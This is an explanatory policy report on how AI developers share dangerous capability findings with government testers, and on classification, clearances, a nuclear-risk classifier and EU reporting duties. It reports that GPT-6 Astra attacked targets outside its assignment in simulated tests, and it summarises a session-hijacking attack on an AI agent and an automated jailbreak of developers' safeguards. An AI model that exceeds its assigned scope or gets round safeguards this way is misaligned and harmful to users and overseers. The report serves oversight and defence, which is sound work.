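After the tests, the institute reports its findings to the developer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. By combining the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, CAISI's testers could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. For its work on safeguards against biological misuse, UK AISI received unreleased prototypes and internal policies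 from OpenAI and sent back more than a dozen detailed reports.

OpenAI chose to tell that story, which reflects well on it, but the story still shows that a tester with deep access can find things the developer missed. A result like developer A's would be harder to act on than a flaw OpenAI could patch in a day, because A has to decide what a whole model should be allowed to teach and then retest it.

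The institutes publish their findings last, if at all. CAISI and UK AISI published joint reports on models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024. One of CAISI's most detailed later reports, from 2025, assessed models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone can download those models, and no testing agreement covers them. Most evaluations under the agreements have no public report, and since June 2026 American readers have had to rely mainly on what developers choose to put in their system cards.

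### What UK AISI makes public

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is not a regulator, and it has said it will not certify any model as safe. The British government has published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that describe cooperation in general terms and create no legal duties. The detailed terms of access for individual tests are not public.

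UK AISI publishes results under a model's name. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking skills, solved 73 percent of its expert-level security challenges. The model also completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control, in 3 of 10 attempts. UK AISI added that the simulated network had no active defenders, so it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected target. Such results show defenders roughly how fast the threat is growing without giving attackers a technique.

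UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In these simulations, the model attacked targets outside its assignment through their software suppliers in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier OpenAI model.

The Astra report is the best evidence that a government tester can publish findings a developer would rather keep out of the news. It doesn't show whether UK AISI could publicly and directly contradict a developer's verdict, because the agreements may let the developer object first, and outsiders can't read those terms. Both reports also concern cyberattacks, whereas UK AISI tends to publish its biological results pooled across several models. Developer A's trial would therefore probably appear as one unnamed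 point in a trend.

For part of 2026 the US administration asked American developers not to give UK AISI their new models before release. It had dropped the request by October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

### The 30-day review

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order that asks for a review before release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out the process.

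1. Government agencies develop a classified benchmark of advanced cyber skills and set a threshold on it.
2. A developer may ask whether its model meets the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American military networks, decides whether to designate it a "covered frontier model."
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners."
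4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure such as power grids.

The 30 days therefore end when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. A May draft of the order allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order rules out any mandatory licence or permit.

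The order doesn't fully list who receives the results. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) run the framework, and the NSA's director makes the main decision after consulting the White House and CISA. Developers and researchers receive the benchmark assessments "as appropriate," which gives developer A no right to see its own assessment. The order doesn't name CAISI, but it gives CAISI's parent, NIST, a consulting role. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) suggests that the review might build on CAISI's existing evaluations. The trusted partners get early access to the model, but the order doesn't promise them the test results.

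The framework that the agencies wrote to carry out the order presumably contains more detail. Stanciuc (2026) reported in early August, in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, that a White House official said the agencies had finished it on time. The White House had still not released the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

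Developer A's finding concerns laboratory work, but the order's threshold covers only hacking. A model that scored 30 in 100 in A's trial and was mediocre at cyberattacks would therefore fall outside the review. If the model is also good at hacking, the government would have it for up to 30 days, and the order does not limit the tests to cyber skills. A should still send its biological result directly to CAISI.

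### What protects the developer's information

Both institutes are public bodies, so a journalist or a rival can ask for their records under freedom-of-information law. Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information qualifies at least when its owner keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Developer A should therefore mark its files as confidential and get the assurance in writing. A 1987 executive order generally requires agencies to warn a company before releasing its confidential commercial information, and the company can object or sue.

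Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act fits the material a company gives CAISI better than it fits CAISI's own test results. The exemption covers commercial information "obtained from" outside the agency, and courts have generally held that this excludes material the agency creates itself, unless releasing that material would reveal the company's information.

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a standard federal contract for joint research, can close much of that gap. The statute behind these contracts forbids the agency to disclose the company's trade secrets. It also lets the agency withhold results of the joint work for up to five years if they would have been confidential had the company supplied them. NIST uses CRADAs for other research, but its May announcement doesn't specify whether the testing agreements are CRADAs. A's lawyers should find out, because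 a transcript may still be dangerous after the five years end.

American freedom-of-information law also has no general exemption for dangerous information. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Navy had refused to release maps and data showing how far an explosion at one of its ammunition stores might reach. The Supreme Court ruled that the exemption the Navy relied on covered only personnel matters, and left it to find another ground, such as classification. If a CAISI biologist writes a memo explaining which step of weapon-making A's task represents, the explanation is not A's trade secret, so CAISI may have to classify it or find another exemption to withhold it. British law does have an exemption for information that would endanger someone's health or safety.

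| What the institute holds | US protection | UK protection |
|---|---|---|
| A's task sheet, prompts and elicitation techniques | Exemption 4 | Section 41 (information given in confidence) and section 43 (commercial interests) |
| The institute's own test results | A CRADA, for up to five years; Exemption 4 where they reveal A's information | Section 43, or section 24 (national security) |
| Internal drafts and advice | Exemption 5, for advice given before a decision | Section 35 or 36 (making policy and conducting public affairs) |
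| Classified material | Exemption 1 | Section 24, or section 23 for material from the security services |
| Hazardous material that is neither commercial nor classified | No general exemption | Section 38 (health and safety) or section 24 |

Most of the British exemptions, but not sections 23 and 41, require officials to weigh the public interest in disclosure. A court can still consider the public interest when deciding whether a duty of confidence exists under section 41.

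Criminal law adds some protection against leaks by officials. Under the US Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's secrets without authority faces up to a year in prison and must be dismissed. But the Act is written for federal officers and employees, so it may not cover staff at the Energy Department's national laboratories, most of which are run by private contractors. If a specialist from one of these laboratories joins the test through the TRAINS Taskforce, A should check what confidentiality agreements that person has signed.

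The simplest protection is to give the institute fewer files. A developer can let testers read the transcripts on its own servers and take away only a summary. If the institute never holds the transcripts, nobody can get them from it through a public records request or by theft.

### Why developers take part, and what they fear

Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said CAISI brings technical, scientific and national security expertise that complements the company's own testing, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. That expertise is a strong reason to work with CAISI on a finding about weapons, because developer A may have no lawful way to get it elsewhere. Customers and the public also trust a government test more than A's own report.

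Companies may also hope that voluntary testing will keep mandatory testing away, but they can't count on it. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to make federal safety standards and independent testing mandatory.

OpenAI, which has long experience of the tests, has publicly argued for giving CAISI more money and responsibility. This is decent evidence that the company finds the tests useful, but it is weaker than it looks. By June the likely alternative was more control by security agencies, and a developer may prefer a small civilian tester with a budget of $10 million.

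The fear of leaks is hard to assess because a leak to a rival might never be discovered. Neither institute is publicly known to have leaked a developer's hazardous finding. Staff also move between developers and government. Collin Burns, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, led CAISI for four days in April 2026 before the White House pushed him out. A tester who leaves to join a developer will remember which prompts worked on a rival's model, so the agreement should bind individuals after they leave.

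Delay worries developers even though the tests are voluntary. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warns in its subtitle of "mandatory implications" in the voluntary framework. These might arise because a company that wants government contracts has a reason to accept a request. Once a government tester has given the company a written warning, releasing the model anyway also becomes much harder to defend in court if someone is later hurt.

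The most serious worry is that the same government tests the model, buys it and may one day regulate it. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. Two months later CAISI announced that it had renegotiated its testing agreement with Anthropic. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon used anything CAISI had learned, but Anthropic had reason to wonder whether it had. The executive order makes this worry more serious, because the NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones. If the NSA discovers that a model can find unknown software flaws, it might want to use the model itself as well as warn others.

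The order calls for confidentiality, protection of intellectual property, and restrictions on use. Developer A should insist on specific terms that let officials use the finding to assess danger and improve safeguards, but bar them from using it in a purchasing decision or an investigation without separate legal authority. A regulator could still demand the same facts later. Another section below covers filings that statutes require.

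For a finding like A's, the case for taking part seems stronger than the case against, because A can't get the specialist's judgment elsewhere and can withhold most of the information at risk or show it on its own screens. A company whose main concern is a dispute with the Pentagon might reasonably decide otherwise, or start with UK AISI.

### Whether a finding reaches another developer

There is no clear public case of a government tester telling one developer about a hazardous capability it had found in another's unreleased model. NIST says the agreements support information-sharing and voluntary product improvements, but its wording could just mean that CAISI exchanges information with each developer separately. Because the contracts are secret, outsiders can't tell whether they forbid such warnings or the warnings happen but go unreported.

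Attack methods are a partial exception. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), by researchers led by UK AISI, describes an automated attack that worked on safeguards from both Anthropic and OpenAI. An institute that breaks one company's filter can evidently try the same method on another's. Public reports also reach everyone at once, so any developer that read the Astra result could check whether its own model attacks targets outside the model's assignment.

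The institute can also use what it learns from A to decide what to test next. If CAISI sees novices succeed at a task with A's model, it can add a similar task to its tests of B's model, under its agreement with B, without mentioning A. B then learns about its own model without learning anything about A's. This protects A's confidentiality better than an anonymous warning, which would be about as easy to trace among CAISI's five announced partners as among the forum's six members. It works only if B gives CAISI access in time and A has agreed to let CAISI reuse the task.

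So A should put its consent in writing when it sends the finding. One sentence is enough, such as "CAISI may use this method to test any developer's model, and may not disclose that we supplied it." Without written consent, a cautious government lawyer may decide that the institute cannot act on the warning, even if A would have been glad to let it.

### Developer A's timeline

The dates below are invented, and we assume that A already has agreements with both institutes. A company without an agreement could be delayed by a month or more while it arranges the contract.

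| Date | What happens | What passes between them |
|---|---|---|
| 7 December 2026 | A's trial ends | Nothing yet |
| 9 December | A notifies CAISI and UK AISI, and warns B separately | The verdict, the scores of 12 and 30 in 100, and the fact that safeguards were off |
| 14 December | A and the institutes agree on tests, named staff and other agencies | The outline of the method, and A's written consent to reuse it |
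| 4 January 2027 | Access opens | Two versions of the model, the task sheet and the marking scheme |
| 4–29 January | Institutes run question sets, and specialists read transcripts on A's servers | Urgent flaws, by telephone on the day a tester finds them |
| 1 February | Institutes send draft reports | Results, and a list of what each institute would like to publish |
| 12 February | Institutes send final reports after A's corrections | An agreed record, with any disagreement stated |
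| 15–26 February | A improves its filters and the institutes retest | The new version, and scores before and after |
| 1–31 March | The NSA has access, if it has designated the model | The model, under the order's confidentiality terms |
| 5 April | B's planned release | Nothing from A |
| Late April | A releases its model | A's system card, and possibly a UK AISI report |

January is too soon for another eight-week trial with novices, so the institutes are more likely to test the model's answers and ask a specialist how useful they are. Their report can support or weaken A's explanation of the result, but it can't confirm the figure of 30 in 100.

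A developer could do the most damage to the record during the corrections in early February. A may fix factual errors and mark trade secrets, but it should not be able to delete a conclusion. If CAISI thinks the new filters are weak and A disagrees, the final report should contain both views, because an agency that reads it in March won't have heard the argument.

B's tests can run on the same schedule. If B gives CAISI its own model on 4 January, CAISI can test it on the same 50 questions and B will have the result by February, with about nine weeks left to act on it before the release. If B waits until March, when its product is nearly finished, the result will probably arrive too late to change much.

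## Classified findings and security clearances

A specialist who reviews a developer's test transcripts may reach a conclusion that the developer's engineers have no legal right to hear. American law keeps some information about weapons secret, and it treats information about nuclear weapons differently from information about other weapons. A developer needs to understand this difference before testing, because testing a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons can leave the developer holding classified information that nobody on its staff can recognize as classified.

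### Who can make a finding secret

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on the production of materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, or on the use of those materials to produce energy. The only exception is data that the government has declassified. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted no matter who produced it, even if no official has marked it.

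Other subjects fall under Executive Order 13526, which the White House issued in 2009. An official may classify information under this order only if the government owns or controls it, produced it, or had someone else produce it. The information must also belong to a listed category, such as the development of weapons of mass destruction, and the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do.

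Developer A's biological trial does not meet the first condition because A designed it, paid for it and ran it on its own model. Officials therefore cannot classify the score, the task sheet or the transcripts, however dangerous they are.

| Subject of the finding | If A produced it alone | If an agency produced it, or paid A to |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon design | Restricted Data, unless the government has declassified it | Restricted Data, unless the government has declassified it |
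| Biological or chemical weapons | Outside the classification rules | An official may classify it |
| A flaw in commercial software | Outside the classification rules | An official may classify it |
| A flaw in a secret government network | A could not lawfully look for it alone | Almost certainly secret |

A can therefore lose control of its biological work by doing it for the government. If A repeats the trial under a federal contract, an official could classify the second set of results. Sending CAISI a copy of the first set probably doesn't give the government control of A's originals, although CAISI can classify what its own staff write about those results. A should finish and date its own report before it signs any agreement that makes later work a joint project.

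No later order appears to have changed these rules. The White House's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010) names the 2009 order and the Atomic Energy Act as the two bases for classification, and sets up common markings for sensitive material that neither covers. The White House's June 2026 order on frontier models does not change the ownership condition. The government itself produces the secret cyber benchmark in that order, so officials could already classify it.

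The government can also restrict a private model without classifying anything. In June 2026 it directed Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by switching them off for every customer, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) describes the directive as an export control order and says the shutdown lasted nineteen days. Developer A's lawyers should not assume they can send an unclassified finding anywhere.

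### A nuclear answer that the company can't check

Suppose developer A also tests its model on nuclear weapons. One of its testers, a physicist with no security clearance, asks the model about a design problem and gets a long answer. Much of it will be textbook physics that the government declassified decades ago. But if the answer includes a correct detail that the government has never declassified, the text is arguably Restricted Data from the moment the model writes it.

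A can't tell whether this has happened. The Energy Department, which runs the American weapons laboratories, has published lists of what it has declassified, but not of what remains secret. Its cleared staff may not confirm or deny the accuracy of weapons information to people without clearances, so they can't answer A's first question, whether the model was right.

No court has decided whether a model's answer can be Restricted Data. The nearest precedent is from 1979, when a federal judge blocked *The Progressive*, an American magazine, from publishing a freelance writer's account of how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had assembled it from public sources and interviews, much as a model assembles an answer from its training data. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, and no higher court ruled on whether the law can bind a private person in this way.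 The government still claims that it can. In 2001 the Energy Department declared that parts of a laser method for enriching uranium were Restricted Data, although an Australian company had developed it privately.

The physicist should stop asking questions, lock down the file and tell A's lawyers. The lawyers can call the Energy Department and report that the company has material needing a classification review, without describing it. Nobody should email the answer to developer B, the Frontier Model Forum or an ordinary CAISI address. Anyone who passes on Restricted Data with reason to believe that it will injure the United States or help a foreign country risks up to ten years in prison. It would be better still to run detailed nuclear tests only with a government partner.

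### What a classified exchange needs

Someone at A needs a security clearance to hear a classified answer from the government. Individuals can't apply for a clearance on their own. A federal agency has to sponsor the application and decides it after a background investigation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process*. To see a particular piece of classified information, a clearance holder must also need it for their work, sign a nondisclosure agreement and attend any required briefing, according to RAND's *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit*.

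The company needs a facility clearance too, which is an official decision that it is eligible to receive classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets most of the companies and people involved, also requires the company's key managers to hold clearances. According to DCSA's *Mitigation Process*, a company is ineligible if foreign owners or interests could dominate its management in a way that might harm classified work. It must declare those interests on a standard form. A company also needs a sponsor with a real need for it to access classified information, and *Getting a Facility Clearance* lists the lack of one among the top reasons for rejection. Developer A may struggle to meet this requirement if it can say only that its next model might contain classified information.

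The work then has to take place in approved rooms, where phones stay outside, and on approved computers with no connection to ordinary networks. Most AI developers work very differently. Former employees told reporters that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, and it had reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers onto security work in August, before the story appeared.

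Citizenship is another obstacle for companies that recruit internationally. With narrow exceptions, only US citizens can hold clearances, and the limited access that some foreigners receive doesn't extend to Restricted Data. If the engineer who best understands A's filters is Canadian, A can't solve its problem by waiting for her clearance.

For citizens, the wait is still longer than A's schedule allows.

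| Step | Average time | Finished, if A starts on 7 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Facility clearance, no foreign-ownership concern | 155 days (2022 figure) | 11 May 2027 |
| Secret clearance | 197 days | 22 June 2027 |
| Top Secret clearance | 243 days | 7 August 2027 |
| Facility clearance with a foreign-ownership concern | About 265 days (2022 figure) | End of August 2027 |

B plans to release its model on 5 April and A in late April, so all these dates are too late. The times for people are DCSA figures for defense contractors, reported in September 2026 by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. For both levels, the final decision took longer than the investigation. The times for companies come from a DCSA briefing that Holland & Knight (2022) summarized. These company times are only a rough guide, because DCSA now says it is "unable to provide a timeline." The Energy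 Department processes its own clearances and reports its times separately.

Some official figures are much shorter. The Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)* (2026) gives 60 days for a Top Secret investigation and 40 for a Secret one, but these figures cover only the investigation, and only the fastest 90 percent of cases. The same report shows DCSA's backlog of investigations rising from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 in the third quarter of the fiscal year. The underlying records may also be wrong. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, cites a 2023 review in which several of seven intelligence organizations had failed to record or report their clearance times accurately.

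The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 percent of the workers it covers start on a preliminary decision, before the full investigation ends. But an interim Secret clearance doesn't cover Restricted Data, so starting early helps less with a nuclear finding. Hiring someone who already has a clearance is quicker, because DCSA takes about two days to approve a move within the Defense Department's system. A would still need its facility clearance first.

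### The engineers who can't be told

Suppose developer A already has two employees with security clearances when experts at the Energy Department review 40 of its model's answers to nuclear questions. The experts find that six answers contain correct details that are still classified, and they tell the two employees which six. The 30 engineers who maintain A's filters have no clearances, so the two employees may not identify the six answers to them, even indirectly, and can't write an ordinary bug report.

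The repair could also give the secret away. If A's filter blocked those six topics and nothing nearby, anyone who compared the old and new versions would know what the government considers worth hiding. The two cleared employees could build the filter themselves in a secure room, but a filter that contained the secret details would be classified too, so A could not run it on the servers its customers use.

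The engineers need a description of dangerous questions that is less specific than the secrets it protects. Only the government can write it safely, because only it knows what to leave out. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons, have produced the best-documented example.

### How Anthropic and the NNSA built a nuclear filter

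The partnership began in April 2024. NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude by trying to draw dangerous answers out of it. They worked in a secure environment, so they could use what they knew about weapons without exposing it. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes a related aim of finding ways to use Claude safely in top secret settings.

The NNSA then wrote a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It classified the list at a level that let Anthropic's team see it. Anthropic doesn't state what that level was, so the list may still be restricted. Anthropic's staff used the list to build a classifier that flags worrying conversations as they happen.

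Secrecy also complicated testing the classifier, because the NNSA couldn't share classified questions and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic instead generated hundreds of invented conversations from examples that the NNSA supplied, ran them through the classifier and sent back the results. NNSA experts checked the labels, Anthropic made changes, and the two repeated the cycle. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of test prompts at more than 300.

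Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, after running it on a share of Claude's real traffic. In the tests, it had caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly.

Readers can also use these three figures to estimate the mix of prompts in the test. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, so 3.8 percent of all prompts must equal 5.2 percent of the harmful ones. That makes about 73 percent of the prompts harmful. If there were 300 prompts, about 220 were harmful and 80 were harmless, and the classifier missed 11 or 12 of the harmful ones.

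Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7 percent of such prompts would have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 80 without a mistake. Even a low false-alarm rate matters because nearly everyone who asks about nuclear physics has an innocent reason. If 100 of every million nuclear conversations are harmful and the false-alarm rate is 1 percent, the classifier would catch about 95 harmful conversations and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

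In real traffic, the classifier raised false alarms when nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, flagging people who were only discussing events. Anthropic resolved these cases with a second tool that summarizes groups of flagged conversations, which gave enough context to see that they were harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's red teamers, who were running routine tests and didn't know it was there. This is better evidence than the invented prompts because nobody had written the red teamers' questions to fit the list, but Anthropic doesn't report how many questions the red teamers asked or how many the classifier missed.

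Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar filters with the NNSA. Sharing the approach gives developers less than sharing the filter or the list behind it would, and each developer may have to ask the NNSA for the list. No other developer appears to have announced such a classifier since. Anthropic lists the classifier as a past project in a later account of its work with the Energy Department and says it hopes for a larger partnership.

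Relations between Anthropic and other parts of the government then broke down over military uses of its models. By May 2026 Anthropic was still expected to supply models for the NSA's classified networks, despite the Pentagon's supply-chain label, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) cites a June report in the New York Times that the NSA had lost access to Anthropic's Mythos model during the dispute. It is not publicly known whether the NNSA's work on the classifier continued. A filter that depends on one agency's list will go out of date if the company and the government stop communicating.

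### Where the method fails

The list can't name the exact design problems that worry the NNSA without revealing secrets, but the less specific it is, the more innocent people it flags. An indicator that covers the whole area of physics around a problem, for example, also flags students. The NNSA has to choose a level of detail in between, and the developer can't judge that choice because it doesn't know what the NNSA left out.

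Digi24's *Guvernul SUA se teme că AI-ul ar putea crea o armă nucleară*, a Romanian account of reporting by WIRED, includes two outside views. Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists welcomed the cooperation but warned that any such filter depends heavily on the people who decide what goes into it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute questioned whether largely unregulated companies should get access to such important security information. Her objection is stronger against the year of secure testing than against the indicator list that followed, because the list exists so that the company doesn't need the secrets.

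The published test is also partly circular, because Anthropic built the classifier from the NNSA's indicators and the test prompts from the NNSA's examples. A high score shows mainly that the classifier follows the NNSA's guidance, and can't show whether that guidance covers the questions a real weapons program would ask. The NNSA could check this by running the finished classifier on secret questions in its own secure room and releasing only the number it missed, for example 4 of 50. The engineers would learn how far to trust the classifier without learning which questions it had missed.

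The filter also screens only the traffic that passes through it, so it can't stop misuse of a stolen copy of Claude or an open-weight model. Someone who spreads a question over several accounts may be hard to detect too.

The method suits biology less well than nuclear weapons. The NNSA and its laboratories hold most American expertise on nuclear weapons, and the law has kept much of it secret since the 1940s. Biological knowledge is spread across universities, companies and several agencies, and most of it is public. A developer can write much of the indicator list from its own transcripts, and it needs the government mainly for a secret judgment about which indicators matter most.

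### Classified testing at CAISI

CAISI's May 2026 agreements provide for testing in classified environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. The main advantage is that testers can ask questions that are themselves secret. A weapons scientist can't type such a question into a model on a developer's servers, because it would then be in the developer's logs.

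In most cases the developer therefore has to transfer the model's weights from its own servers to the secret computer. The government also needs chips that can run the model. The Decoder reported that intelligence agencies lacked enough of Nvidia's latest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others, while Mythos could run on older ones. The White House had approved $9 billion for new chips, but Congress still had to agree. Until the agencies have the new chips, they may have to test whichever model their hardware can run, even if another model has more worrying abilities.

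Elicitation is also harder in this setting. If testers train the model further on secret material to draw out more of its ability, the new version may contain that material, so they could not return it to the developer. At best, the developer would get a description of the result for a model its staff could never examine.

A 2026 cyber test shows how the public can end up with differing accounts of a secret result when nobody prepares a public version. Anthropic and intelligence agencies had used Mythos to look for weaknesses in highly sensitive government systems. The government could classify the findings because they concerned its own networks. Senator Mark Warner then told a hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed this to the head of the NSA. An unnamed official later told the Associated Press that the model had identified certain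 weaknesses within hours, which did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, so the public had no official record against which to check either claim.

Under the June executive order, both the tests and the threshold for passing them can be secret. Holland & Knight (2026) warns that developers will know little about the threshold that triggers federal interest. In August, the White House would not disclose who had seen the finished framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

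De Mooy proposes publishing the threshold and keeping the methods secret. Export rules have worked this way for decades, with public limits on encryption strength or processor speed so that companies know when they need permission. A threshold for AI would be harder to set, because the ability to break into a network can't be measured as simply as the length of an encryption key. Even so, a rough public threshold would let a developer know to expect a review, and would reveal almost nothing about the secret questions.

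### Developer A's two findings

On the nuclear path, the Energy Department collects the physicist's file in December. Neither A nor its staff have clearances, and they won't get them before the late April release. A can still get a usable safeguard if the NNSA does the classified part alone and gives A's engineers a list they are allowed to read. Anthropic's classifier took more than a year, so A probably can't have its own by April unless the Frontier Model Forum passes on enough of Anthropic's method to shorten the work.

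Meanwhile, A's engineers can block detailed questions about weapon design in general. They don't need to know which details are secret to do this, and a filter that broad doesn't reveal which ones are. It will annoy some students and historians, but that is acceptable for a few months. A should narrow the filter when the NNSA's list arrives.

The biological path needs no clearance at the start. A's staff already know that 30 people in 100 finished the task with the model, and every engineer at A can read the transcripts if the company permits it. Before the government's specialist arrives on 4 January, A should record in a dated document which steps the model helped with most and why it believes the task resembles part of weapon-making. If the specialist later classifies a memo that reaches the same conclusion, A can prove that its document came first and keep using it.

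The specialist may also know something A doesn't, such as that only two of the steps would matter to a real attacker. Intelligence agencies use a tear line to separate the secret part of a report from a less sensitive version written for wider use. A should ask for such a version before the tests begin. It could read, "Give priority to questions about steps 4 and 7." The engineers could act on that in February without being told why. If the agency decides that even the step numbers are secret, A can strengthen its filters for all the steps and ask the specialist to test them again.

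## Confidential reports that the law requires

Developer A could release its model in late April without talking to CAISI or developer B, because both exchanges are voluntary. It has less choice about reporting to regulators. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most capable AI models, and how much a regulator learns about A's trial depends on which law applies. The EU's regulator would probably learn nearly everything about the trial, while California might receive nothing through its confidential channel.

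### What the EU's AI Office receives

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, or risks of large-scale harm. Developers can follow a code of practice to help show that they comply. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a company that signs its Safety and Security chapter promises to send to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. A company may refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, but it must then show in another way that it complies with the Act.

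The main document is a Model Report, due by the time the model goes on the European market. It must include every test result relevant to a systemic risk, describe the tasks, scoring and elicitation, and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The developer must also send any particular session that matters to understanding the risk, and the AI Office can ask for more.

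These rules cover most of what developer A planned to keep to a few people. Suppose 4 of the 100 transcripts from its trial contain an answer that would work for the real task. Five transcripts drawn at random would include at least one of those four about 19 percent of the time. Even if the draw misses all four, A has to include them in the report, because a transcript with real help in making a weapon plainly matters to understanding the risk.

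A signatory may redact the Model Report only where national security laws that bind it require the redaction. A would therefore leave out its file on nuclear weapons and anything an American official had classified. It would include the transcripts of its own biological trial, which officials can't classify. A's lawyers might argue that US export controls also count as national security law, but the code doesn't define the term.

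Any public version is only a summary, and the developer may remove details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

The code also calls for any available reports by independent outside evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality duties allow. If A's agreement with CAISI forbids A to pass on CAISI's report, the AI Office may never see it. A could avoid this by asking in December for permission to include the report.

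### Who may read the report and pass it on

*Article 78*, the EU AI Act's confidentiality rule, requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets, classified information and public security. They may request only data that they strictly need, and they must protect it against hackers and delete it once they no longer need it.

The article doesn't limit how many people may read a Model Report. It requires a security clearance only for the files of police, immigration and asylum authorities that build their own high-risk AI systems. The number of readers is probably small, though. Before the AI Office's full powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Having few readers reduces the risk of a leak but also limits how closely the office can study a long report on a laboratory trial.

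Members of the public can request Commission documents under a separate EU regulation from 2001. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security, so it could withhold A's transcripts even if a court decided they were not trade secrets.

A has little control over where its report goes next. Article 78 lets the Commission share confidential information, without A's consent, with regulators outside the EU that have an adequate confidentiality arrangement. CAISI and UK AISI are not regulators, so this clause probably doesn't cover them. The article also leaves authorities free to circulate warnings across borders, so the Commission could presumably warn other developers about a kind of danger without naming A.

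Some critics think the article protects companies too much. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that the article seems to balance trade secrets against regulators' needs but in practice works against disclosure, and called for access on confidential but enforceable terms. The criticism is weaker for general-purpose models, because the Commission can now demand information about them and the law lists no exception for trade secrets.

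### The Commission's first requests

The Commission gained that power on 2 August 2026. *Article 91* (European Commission) lets it request a developer's safety documentation and anything else it needs to judge whether the developer complies. The Commission must state the purpose and deadline of each request and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. It can also obtain access to the model, and can fine a developer €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

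The European Commission sent its first information requests in late August to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. The Commission did not name the recipients at the time. Its vice-president Henna Virkkunen later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety and about 20 had received questions about copyright. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

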